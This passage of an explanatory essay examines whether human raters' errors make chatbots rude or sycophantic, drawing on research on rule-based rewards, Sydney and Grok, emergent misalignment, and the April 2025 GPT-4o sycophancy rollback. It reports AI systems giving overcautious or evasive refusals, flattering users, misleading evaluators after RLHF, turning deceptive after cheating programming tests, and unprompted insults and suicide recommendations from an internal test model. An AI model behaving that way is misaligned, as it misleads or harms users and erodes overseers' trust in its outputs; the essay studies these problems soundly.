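To test whether vague instructions produce a judgmental model, a developer would need to give the same prompts to two similar groups of raters, only one of which has precise instructions about tone, and compare the resulting models. OpenAI's raters had detailed instructions about refusals. Their experience supports the claim that unclear instructions can cause over-refusal, but no measurement supports the warning that they can also make a model judgmental.

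### The American hotline

The same paper gives a second example of unclear instructions. In one experiment, raters ranked replies to people who had written about self-harm, and some favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

The raters presumably meant well. A reply with a specific number seems more useful than one without, and a rater who knows that number may not consider where the user lives. Their preference was still an error under Coyne's extension account, since OpenAI wanted replies that worked for users anywhere. It is a better example of a shared error than the missing refusals, because the raters preferred the wrong answer. Mu and colleagues attribute the error to underspecified instructions, which leave raters to rely on their personal biases.

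The researchers don't report how many raters did this or whether the preference reached a finished model. In the printed examples, the reply with an American hotline came from the model trained without safety labels. The model trained with raters' safety labels suggested talking to someone but gave no number, and the researchers faulted it for not encouraging the user to seek professional help. So the hotline story shows that instructions can leave room for a well-intentioned bias among raters, but it doesn't show whether that bias reaches the model.

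### Replacing the instructions with rules

The researchers' remedy was to rewrite the instructions so that a model could apply them. They broke the policy down into 21 propositions, each a statement about an answer that is either true or false. For example, a proposition might state that the answer contains a short apology, expresses an inability to comply, or contains "judgmental language that criticizes the user's request". Other propositions cover threats and insults. Rules then state which combinations make an answer ideal, acceptable or unacceptable for each type of request, and a judgmental refusal is always unacceptable.

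A language model grades the answer against one proposition at a time. It replies yes or no, and the method uses the probability of "yes" as the grade. Grading propositions separately proved more accurate than asking for an overall score under a long policy.

The method adds these numbers to the reward model's score:

R_total = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Here R_rm is the ordinary reward model's score, each φ is one of the grader's probabilities or a combination of them, and each w is a weight that sets how much the reward rises or falls. To fit the weights, the researchers used four model-written answers to each prompt. For a request that called for a refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two bad refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and one answer with forbidden content. This ensures that the data include bad examples, which the raters' instructions had not done.

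For each pair in which one answer should beat the other, fitting minimises the penalty

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

which reaches zero once the better answer leads by at least 1.

Suppose the reward model scores a judgmental refusal 2.0 and a plain one 1.5, and the grader puts the probability of being judgmental at 0.95 for the first and 0.05 for the second. With a weight of −1 on that proposition, the totals are 1.05 and 1.45. The plain refusal leads by 0.4, which is short of the required margin of 1, so a penalty of 0.6 remains. With a weight of −2, the totals are 0.1 and 1.4, and the penalty falls to zero. A firm refusal involves only 20 such weights, and fitting them takes a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop.

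The researchers still had to label 518 answers by hand to check the grader and reword its questions. The raters had scored about 23,500 answers, four for each of 5,871 prompts. When the researchers cut the raters' data to 518 answers, the resulting model did slightly worse on both safety and over-refusal than the model trained on all of it, and only 1.2% of its refusals were in the ideal style. The comparison is rough because different people labelled the two sets, but it suggests that a few hundred labels are much more useful for checking written rules than for teaching a reward model by example.

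Rules are also quicker to correct than labels. If a proposition is badly worded, researchers can reword it, and the change applies to every answer from then on. The researchers tried their rules on a reward model trained with safety labels from an older policy. Those labels had made the language model overcautious, and none of its refusals were in the new ideal style. Adding the rules raised the share of refusals in that style to 75.2% without any relabelling.

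The grader has to be accurate, however. On the hand-labelled answers, the largest grader judged 93.6% of the propositions correctly, and 91.2% for the proposition about judgment. A medium-sized grader judged 74.8% of the propositions correctly. The researchers had adjusted the grader's questions using these same answers, so its accuracy on new ones may be lower.

The rules also do much less about tone when the model is supposed to help. For safe requests, the grader doesn't check for threats or insults. It estimates whether an answer is judgmental, and this estimate can affect the reward, but the rules that rank the answers don't use it. Answer B to the question about rice, which gives the right advice along with a scolding, could therefore count as an ideal answer. OpenAI designed the rules to prevent bad refusals and unnecessary ones, and they mostly don't cover helpful answers with a nasty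 tone.

OpenAI reports in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it has used the method since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini. The company suggests that developers could also use rules to shape a model's personality, but acknowledges that rules are harder to write for subjective qualities. It also acknowledges that replacing human judgments with a model's reduces human oversight and may amplify the model's biases.

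### Earlier accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had linked unclear instructions to bad behaviour before the experiment with rules. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that undesired behaviour after RLHF "can arise when instructions to labelers were underspecified". The examples include advice on committing crimes, refusals of innocent requests and excessive hedging. Ouyang and colleagues had already foreseen such refusals when they considered training InstructGPT to decline some requests.

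The GPT-4 report includes an example of an answer that is both abrasive and overcautious. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version of GPT-4 refused, classed cigarettes among illegal or harmful products, and told the user that smoking is bad for them. A later version listed places to buy them, though it still opened and closed with warnings about smoking. OpenAI doesn't say which labels or instructions, if any, caused the early answer. It addressed the problem partly with an early form of rule-based reward, in which GPT-4 itself classified answers using a written rubric.

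Anthropic described a similar problem a few months earlier and was more definite about the cause. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) write that an assistant Anthropic had trained with lightly instructed raters from Mechanical Turk and elsewhere often refused to discuss controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They attribute this to raters who rewarded evasiveness. When two replies differed in harm, raters only had to pick the less harmful one. Since "I can't answer that" is about as harmless as a reply can be, a rater could apply the standard perfectly and still teach the model to avoid the question.

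The researchers later told raters to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. They used the new instruction only to compare finished models, while the assistant's reward model still relied on the old labels. Raters judged the assistant less harmless as training continued, probably because it became more evasive and the new instruction penalised evasiveness. Anthropic had also switched from Mechanical Turk and Upwork to workers from Surge AI, so the instruction may not explain every difference from the earlier results. The company kept the rule against evasiveness in later tests, including those in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023).

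*Constitutional AI* also describes harshness that can't have come from human ratings of harmlessness, because the method used none. People labelled replies only for helpfulness, while a model chose the more harmless of two replies according to written principles. With too much training, the assistant could become "overly harsh" towards people who made harmful requests, or add stock reassurances that they were valued and cared for. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage accusatory replies, and the tone seemed to improve, though this was their impression, not a measurement. Written principles can leave gaps, as instructions to raters can, and a model applying them may then choose replies that scold the user.

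### A reward that makes blanket refusal unprofitable

By August 2025, OpenAI had changed what it rewarded. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that the company used for GPT-5. Earlier models had learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. The newer method judges the answer instead, and calculates

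reward = helpfulness × safety

with both factors between 0 and 1. Forbidden content gets a safety score of 0 and so earns nothing, however useful it is. A stock refusal of a safe question might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1, while a good answer could earn 0.9. That is a much wider gap than the near-tie that led the earlier model to refuse everything.

When a model can't safely do what the user wants, it can still get a high helpfulness score by explaining why and suggesting an alternative. Yuan and colleagues found that this approach made answers more helpful and improved safety on requests that could serve legitimate or harmful ends. Training starts with example answers that teach the model to decline courteously. But the reward has no separate score for tone, so a condescending answer loses reward only if the model that scores helpfulness marks it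 down.

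## Rude and flattering chatbots: which can be traced to raters

OpenAI could trace its model's blanket refusals to the ratings because its researchers had the labels, the instructions and the reward model. Outsiders have none of these for the chatbots best known for insulting people, but they can still examine what each chatbot did, what its developer has disclosed about the ratings, and what else could explain the behaviour.

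### Sydney

Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, internally codenamed Sydney, to a limited group in February 2023. It insulted and threatened users in some longer conversations. In one widely shared exchange, it insisted that the year was still 2022 and told the user who corrected it that they had not been a good user.

That same month Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued that Sydney had received little or no RLHF. Willison, in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, quotes Branwen's suggestion that OpenAI would not have given Microsoft "the crown jewels of years of user feedback" or the data it had paid freelancers to produce. Microsoft would then have had to build its own dataset. ChatGPT had come out at the end of November 2022, which left about two and a half months to collect preference labels, train a reward model, get reinforcement learning to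 work and connect the result to a search engine. Branwen later conceded that Microsoft's chief executive had seen the underlying model the previous summer, so the company may have had closer to six months. A six-week contract for labels would fit either period, but the remaining steps would have been much harder to finish in time for a team that had never done them. Branwen thought that engineers facing a fixed deadline would have trained the model to imitate sample conversations instead.

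He also argued from Sydney's behaviour. A model that only imitates conversations can still produce every kind of character in its pre-training text, including people who lose their temper. If a conversation starts to resemble a quarrel, it will most likely continue as one, and each hostile message makes the next more likely. Reinforcement learning can penalise a hostile reply even when it would be a natural continuation. Sydney also repeated itself, which untuned models tend to do and raters presumably dislike.

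Microsoft has confirmed only part of this. After OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft said that Bing had been running on an early version of it. Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering, described improving the model through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) and testing it in simulated conversations, but she didn't mention reinforcement learning. On 1 March, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, said that its new conversation modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Branwen took this to mean that the earlier model had lacked RLHF, and he considers the question settled. But Parakhin was describing the March models, so the February model may still have had some RLHF. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses. This supports the idea that Microsoft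 hurried, but doesn't show which kind of training it left out.

Some people who discussed Branwen's argument thought that the sample conversations were poor. They pointed out that an earlier OpenAI model and an early version of Google's LaMDA had no RLHF either, yet didn't repeat themselves as Sydney did, so skipping RLHF is not enough to produce a Sydney. Others replied that ordinary tests miss the difference RLHF makes, because it shows mainly when users try to provoke the model, and people had been trying to provoke ChatGPT for months with much less effect. Microsoft could easily have handled both the sample conversations and RLHF badly.

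Parakhin gave a more mechanical explanation. In long conversations, the model lost track of who had said what. If a user kept making rude remarks, it began to predict the user's next message instead of answering. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to a few turns. Bing could also search the web, so when a user asked about Sydney, the model might retrieve news reports of Sydney's worst behaviour and continue in the same style.

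None of these explanations involves a rater who preferred an insult. If Branwen is right, the best-known abrasive chatbot behaved that way because it was trained without human ratings, which the company skipped partly because they are expensive and slow to collect. In that case, better training for raters would not have helped.

### Grok and milder complaints about tone

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and praised Adolf Hitler. xAI apologized and blamed a change to code outside the language model. For 16 hours, the change had restored old instructions that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it gave extremist replies to extremist posts. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please.

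On xAI's account, raters had no part in the episode, and much of the hostility was a kind of agreeableness, since Grok was copying its users. xAI had an interest in blaming a few lines of text that it could delete the same day, and its account leaves open why Grok's training let it follow those instructions to such an extent. But the explanation is plausible, because Sydney also seems to have matched the tone of the text it was responding to, and instructions added after training can change a model's manner without new labels.

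Developers have also admitted to milder problems with tone. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after users complained that it was too formal. In its announcement, the company cited reactions to the finished model and didn't blame raters or their instructions. A cold manner could come from ratings, but also from example answers, written rules or a deliberate attempt to reduce flattery.

### How one narrow fault can spread

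Even if no famous case began with raters, rewarding one kind of bad answer might make a model hostile in general. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate answers to 6,000 coding requests. The answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

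According to a summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when the training code was secure, or when the training conversations presented insecure code as teaching material, so flaws in the code were not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned to act like an assistant that would secretly give a user dangerous code, and it then acted that way elsewhere.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Models trained on any of these sets gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, while models trained on correct answers did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained to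 give bad car maintenance advice listed robbing a bank first when asked for quick ways to make money.

These models had all learned by imitating written answers, which contain much more information than a rating. Wang and colleagues tested whether a score alone could have the same effect. They used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, with an automatic grader that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice. The model became more malicious as training went on, and in its reasoning it sometimes adopted another character, such as a "bad boy persona". The effect was stronger in a version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

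These experiments all rewarded wrong answers on purpose, so they may not show that raters' mistakes would make a chatbot hostile. Less deliberate faults had much smaller effects.

| What the model learned from | Malicious answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Deliberately wrong advice or insecure code | Common |
| A grader that rewards deliberately wrong answers | Common in many fields |
| Successful cheating on programming tests | None, but more deception |
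| Answers in which people had made ordinary mistakes | Under 1%, leaving out models that had become incoherent |

A hurried rater who misses errors is more like a programming test that the model can cheat than a grader that seeks out wrong answers. The data in the last row came from people who wrote insecure functions or poor answers to maths problems, presumably while trying to do well. Models trained on their work became malicious only when they also stopped making sense. Training on good human answers had nearly the same effect, so the mistakes were probably not the cause.

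Misalignment also depends on the share of bad data. When Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it appeared only once 75% of the data was insecure. By some estimates, more than a quarter of crowdworkers' preferences are wrong, but that figure isn't comparable to the 25% for health advice because it measures wrong labels, not wrong example answers. A model trained on a wrong example answer learns to write that answer, whereas the reward still favours the better answer despite a wrong preference label if most labels on similar pairs are right.

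The experiments also provide little evidence about tone. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical, so a reply that scolded a user for leaving rice on the counter would not have counted. The researchers did not reward a model for scolding and then check whether it became hostile elsewhere.

### Insults that nobody asked for

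A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI kept for internal tests is the closest thing to a documented case of a reward making a chatbot rude. OpenAI trained this "helpful-only" model to answer every request, including those for cruel insults and for instructions on self-harm. To do this, it removed refusals from the examples and then trained the model against a reward model.

When Wang and colleagues gave this model 44 test prompts, about 7% of its answers were misaligned. In around half of those, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked an innocent question about a problem in their life. Most of the others were lists of insults that the user hadn't requested, or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. The researchers think the behaviour spread from the training in compliance. Further training on harmless human-written data sometimes raised the rate, up to threefold.

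A rater could have followed the instructions for such a model perfectly. If the task is to answer every request and the user asks for an insult, the best answer is a good insult. The model then has to learn from other examples that insults are unwelcome unless requested. The case resembles the missing refusals in OpenAI's safety data, where raters also correctly scored what they saw. But Wang and colleagues don't describe the labels behind the reward model, and they are unsure whether other models would behave the same way. Ordinary assistants also get far more training in when not to be cruel.

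### Characters inside the model

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to study why training a model on bad car advice could lead it to suggest bank robbery. This tool splits a model's internal activity into millions of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. The researchers compared GPT-4o before and after training on wrong answers, selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and turned each one up or down to see how the model's answers changed. Ten features had an especially strong effect on misalignment.

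The most powerful feature responded to speech by morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it "toxic persona". Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down made the damaged models behave better. Several others responded to sarcasm, and one to scathing reviews full of words such as "pathetic". GPT-4o had apparently learned to imitate unpleasant characters during pre-training, and training on wrong answers made it more likely to do so.

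Later work supports this picture. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four models with public parameters. When they turned up a single feature in an aligned model, as many as 62% of its answers became misaligned. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features become less active in misaligned models, and that turning these back up can restore good behaviour.

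Sarcasm and contempt matter most for the claim about raters. If raters consistently rewarded scolding, training might strengthen a contemptuous character that the model had already learned from its pre-training text, and the model might then do worse things than scold. This worry is reasonable, and developers could test it with little compute by rewarding condescension in a small model. The features may also help developers detect misalignment early. In Wang and colleagues' data mixtures, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, before the model gave any misaligned answers.

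### What raters usually reward

The main reason to doubt that raters make chatbots rude is that people tend to prefer answers that please them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) showed that five AI assistants of the time shifted their answers towards what users seemed to believe. It also analysed an existing set of human preference labels. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, that analysis found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Those assistants are long out of date, but the finding about preferences concerns the human raters.

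Raters also respond to confidence. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) asked one group of crowdworkers to score answers from 1 to 5 and another group to mark specific errors in the same answers. An unnecessary refusal lowered the score by nearly one point, more than any other error. Factual errors lowered it much less. A model trained on these scores would therefore not have learned to refuse everything, but it might have learned to make things up.

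The researchers then told several models to answer either hesitantly or with authority and hid the instructions from the raters. Scores for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. The researchers checked 300 examples of each error type themselves to find out whether the confident answers were better. Crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors by about 5 percentage points in the hesitant answers and about 22 points in the assertive ones.

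A preference for confidence could make a model blunter, since an answer without hedges or softening sounds more confident. It might also help answer B to the rice question, because a speaker who thinks any adult should know a fact sounds certain of it. But an answer can be both assertive and polite, and Hosking and colleagues didn't ask raters to compare a confident answer with a contemptuous one. Fewer than 1% of the answers in their first experiment were marked as harmful or offensive, too few to measure how much raters mind being insulted. They found that Llama 2, which had gone through RLHF, sounded more assertive than another model at the same level of quality, but they call this evidence preliminary.

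Training can also make a model better at persuading raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the model was more convincing but no better at the tasks. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24% for the reading questions and 18% for the programs. They were trying to judge correctly, but the model had learned, for example, to select evidence that supported a wrong answer, and a few minutes were not enough to detect this.

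Hurried raters are likely to miss a hidden mistake and reward it, but they can usually notice a rude remark without doing any research. Rating errors are therefore much more likely to produce a pleasant but unreliable model than a rude one. The most likely exceptions are answers in which rudeness looks like something raters have been told to look for, such as a firm warning.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

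OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become very sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

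A made-up example shows how a modest change in weights could have such a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 below a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 1 above. The flattering answer's total reward is then 0.2 lower than the frank one's if the weights are 80% primary signal and 20% thumbs, but 0.1 higher if they are 60% and 40%. If 10% of answers are flattering at the start and β = 0.05, as in the earlier examples, exact optimisation would make 0.2% of answers flattering under the first weights and 45% under the second.

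Human judgments clearly contributed, but they came from users, not paid raters. The users had no training or labelling instructions, and a thumbs-up may mean only that an answer was pleasant to read. OpenAI doesn't describe what went into the primary signal. If it included labels from paid raters who had been given instructions, those labels were limiting the effect of the users' feedback. That would be a good argument for preparing raters carefully, though to prevent flattery rather than rudeness.

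OpenAI's checks missed the model's sycophancy. The new model did well in automatic tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model was slightly off, and several worried about its tone, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction. OpenAI later said this was the wrong call and promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release. A model that scolded its users would probably have done badly in the same trial, so the process was better suited to catching rudeness than flattery.

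### When training amplifies flattery

A general preference for agreement doesn't make every model more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* works out when it does, and the result applies equally to scolding or any other behaviour. Suppose the starting model shows the behaviour in a share p of its answers to a question, and the reward model scores those answers higher than the others by Δ on average. When the KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, training changes the share by about

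p(1 − p) · Δ / β

The behaviour becomes more common if Δ is positive and less common if it is negative. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so for the same Δ and β, a behaviour that starts at 50% changes about 25 times as much as one that starts at 1%. A model that almost always corrects a false belief will therefore keep doing so at first, even if the reward slightly favours agreement. Under heavier training, a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can matter more than the average.

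Whether Δ is positive depends on how strongly raters feel as well as how many prefer agreement. Suppose that in nine out of ten pairs, 60% of raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user, but in the tenth, where the user's belief is dangerous, only 1% do. Most raters then prefer agreement in nine of the ten pairs, and 54% of all labels favor it. The Bradley–Terry model converts each split into a score gap, which is 0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.60 for the tenth. The average is −0.09, so training would slightly reduce agreement. Similarly, near-unanimous disgust at a few scolding answers could outweigh mild approval of many others, provided that the reward model learns the strength of that disgust accurately.

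To see how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a false belief, for instance by having the user suggest a wrong answer. They generated 64 answers that agreed with each mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of several answers, sycophancy increased on those questions and fell on the rest.

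The reward favoured correction on most questions, so its bias toward flattery was weaker than "raters love flattery" would suggest. The scores also can't show who introduced that bias, since developers train public reward models on many kinds of data.

Developers could test the conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that raters may reward agreement because it seems kinder to the user or because they share the user's mistake. Raters are more likely to share the mistake if they wrote the question themselves, as Anthropic's early raters did, so their labels should produce more sycophancy than labels from independent raters. The effect on rudeness might be the reverse, because a rater who wrote the question is the one being scolded. Having different people write the questions and rate the answers, in order to reduce flattery, could therefore make scolding easier to overlook.

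### Does warmth make a model less accurate?

A developer worried about an abrasive model might train it to be warmer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested how this affects accuracy. They took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots, had each chatbot reply rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models on the result. They asked the original and warm models up to 500 questions from each of four tests, covering medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

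The warm models made more mistakes on all four. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The gap also depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 points |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 points |
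| A false belief | 11.0 points |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In these averages, the gap reaches the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract only when the user expressed sadness or a false belief. Even the smaller gaps matter for medical questions. A model trained this way seems least likely to correct people when they are unhappy.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so training had not generally damaged them. They still refused harmful requests. Their answers were shorter, but this accounted for little of the difference. Most importantly, when the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original to 13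 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also reduced accuracy, though less consistently.

"Cold" here meant direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The experiment suggests that developers should be careful about treating every complaint of coldness as a fault, but not that insulting people makes a model more accurate. Raters had no role in the training, because the models imitated rewritten text, but preference training could push a model in the same direction if raters prefer warm answers. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, and the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes the same pattern of errors and agreement with false beliefs.

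Developers may be able to separate kindness from agreement. Answer A to the question about rice is polite, but the advice is still to throw the food away. The warm training data put more weight on empathy than on correcting mistakes, and a developer who rewarded both might lose less accuracy.

### Harm to users

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) measured the effect of flattery on people directly, whereas extra errors on a test are only a sign of possible harm. In two experiments, 1,604 participants talked to a chatbot about personal conflicts or read its responses. Those who got a sycophantic response became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use that model again, so their ratings would have clearly encouraged a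 developer to keep the flattery.

The harm from rude chatbots is harder to measure from the published cases. Screenshots of Sydney and Grok show threats and slurs but not how they affected the people who read them, and in many of the most extreme conversations, users were trying to provoke the model. The suicide recommendations from OpenAI's helpful-only model could clearly have been dangerous, but they appeared in an internal test. To measure the harm from milder scolding, a developer could give similar users the same advice in different tones and see how many follow it.

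## Ways to need fewer ratings or get better ones

If raters push a model towards scolding or flattery, developers can get better judgments from the people they hire or have a model do some of the judging. Either way, they can test what the reward model has learned before they use it to train a language model.

### Hidden test questions

A developer can mix questions with known answers into the ordinary work and pay a bonus to raters who get them right. Raters don't know which questions are tests, so the safest way to earn the bonus is to answer them all carefully. In the earlier budget of one label on each of 100,000 pairs, adding one test question for every twenty ordinary ones would cost $12,500 plus the bonuses.

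In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that a test question needs a clear answer and must look like all the others. If careful raters would split evenly on a question, a wrong answer isn't evidence of low effort. To find clear questions, the researchers pick the pairs of responses for which a reward model's predicted preference is furthest from 50%. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the most certain tenth of predictions matched the recorded labels more than 90% of the time. They suggest that experts then check the selected pairs.

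They tested the idea on 90 people from Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. Each person picked the safer of two answers to nine prompts, two of which were tests, and could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by passing both. Half the raters saw tests that looked like ordinary questions. The other half saw the same questions with an added sentence telling them which answer to choose, a common attention check in surveys.

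| Type of test | Accuracy on other questions, raters who passed | Accuracy on other questions, raters who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary question | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Tells the rater what to choose | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking tests separated careful raters from careless ones somewhat better. The researchers offered everyone a bonus, so the trial doesn't show whether bonuses improve ratings. Two test questions are too few for real use, because someone who clicks at random passes both a quarter of the time. The researchers recommend using between a few tens and a hundred.

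### How raters respond to a bonus

Suppose a rater pays attention to some share of the questions and guesses on the rest. She gets a clear test question right whenever she pays attention and half the time when she guesses, so a rater who pays attention to 90% of the questions gets 95% of the test questions right on average. The table shows a rater's chance of a bonus if the pass mark is 85%.

| Questions she attends to | Chance of a bonus with 20 tests | Chance of a bonus with 100 tests |
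|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 87% | 96% |
| 60% | 41% | 13% |

With more tests, a rater who neglects much of her work is far less likely to get the bonus, but slacking off slightly becomes less risky. Dropping from 90% attention to 80% lowers her chance of the bonus by about 12 percentage points with 20 tests, but by only 4 with 100. The developer can raise the pass mark, but will then sometimes refuse a bonus to people who did the work properly.

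The main theoretical result in the golden-questions paper describes this problem. If raters' effort were fixed, the element of luck in who gets the bonus would disappear exponentially fast as the number of tests, n, grew. Because raters adjust their effort to the pass mark, the variance in the outcome shrinks only in proportion to

1 / √(n log n)

Taken literally, going from 20 tests to 100 leaves 36% of the original variance.

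*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a bonus with pay that rises steadily with the share of checks a rater passes. The paper measures how far the developer falls short of what it could achieve by seeing raters' effort directly. With a bonus, this shortfall also shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. With steadily rising pay, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so five times as many checks cut it to a fifth. The results assume that raters dislike uncertain pay. According to the golden-questions paper, a pass mark still gives the developer clearer control over how carefully raters work.

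Neither paper deals with errors that raters share. *How Humans Help LLMs* treats a careless rater as someone who guesses, which produces random error. But a developer could also use test questions to counter a shared preference for scolding, by including pairs like answers A and B to the question about rice. A rater who kept choosing B would fail, and the developer could explain why.

The developer's own staff would have to settle the correct answers to such questions. If the answers came from a reward model that had already learned to favour scolding, it might score B far above the alternative, and the developer would pay bonuses for the fault it wanted to remove. Bonuses also suit only the extension account of a rater's job, in which raters apply the developer's standard. If the developer wants to know whether people find answer B offensive, paying them to say yes makes their answers useless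 for finding out.

### Asking the same question twice

Developers more often check raters by having an expert judge some of the same pairs. When tastes differ, the expert will often disagree with even a perfectly careful rater, so this method takes many checks. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that on three of four preference datasets, an expert would need to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater to tell a fully attentive rater from one who guesses on 10–20% of the questions. This is the best case, where the expert knows exactly how the population's preferences split on each pair. At the worked budget's $4 per check, checking 300 labels would cost $1,200 per rater, and a rater working 20 hours a week would need a week and a half to produce them.

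They propose asking raters some questions twice. The chance that a rater gives the same label both times is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where η is the share of questions she attends to and δ/2 is the chance that she changes her mind even when she is paying attention. If δ is 0.02, a rater who repeats 47 of 50 labels is attending to about 90% of the questions, and one who repeats 40 is attending to about 61%. Fifty repeats cost $125, although with so few, luck alone can shift the estimate by 10 percentage points.

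Asking raters the same question more than once avoids the problem of differing tastes because it compares each rater only with herself, but it still doesn't detect a rater who consistently prefers scolding responses.

### Models that point out flaws

Raters who miss an error may still recognise it when someone points it out. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to write critiques of code for raters to read.

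OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one, so that it would know where the errors were. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on these rankings with ordinary RLHF. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who took a median of about 50 minutes per review. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

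The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without critiques rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. These figures suggest that a critic is useful for deciding what to recheck, though they don't directly test how much critiques help, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. At $4 per review, finding one bad label would cost about $17 among flagged answers and $67 among answers chosen at random.

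CriticGPT also invented bugs. Contractors who used it wrote more complete reviews than contractors working without it, and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone. But McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce consistent biases of their own. If every rater reads comments from the same critic, such a bias becomes a shared error. A critic that comments only on accuracy could draw every rater's attention away from tone. The researchers assumed that finding more bugs would lead to a better model, but didn't test this because the experiment would have been expensive.

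Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who get a persuasive explanation may always defer to the model, much like raters who copy a chatbot's verdict.

### Sending only the hard items to people

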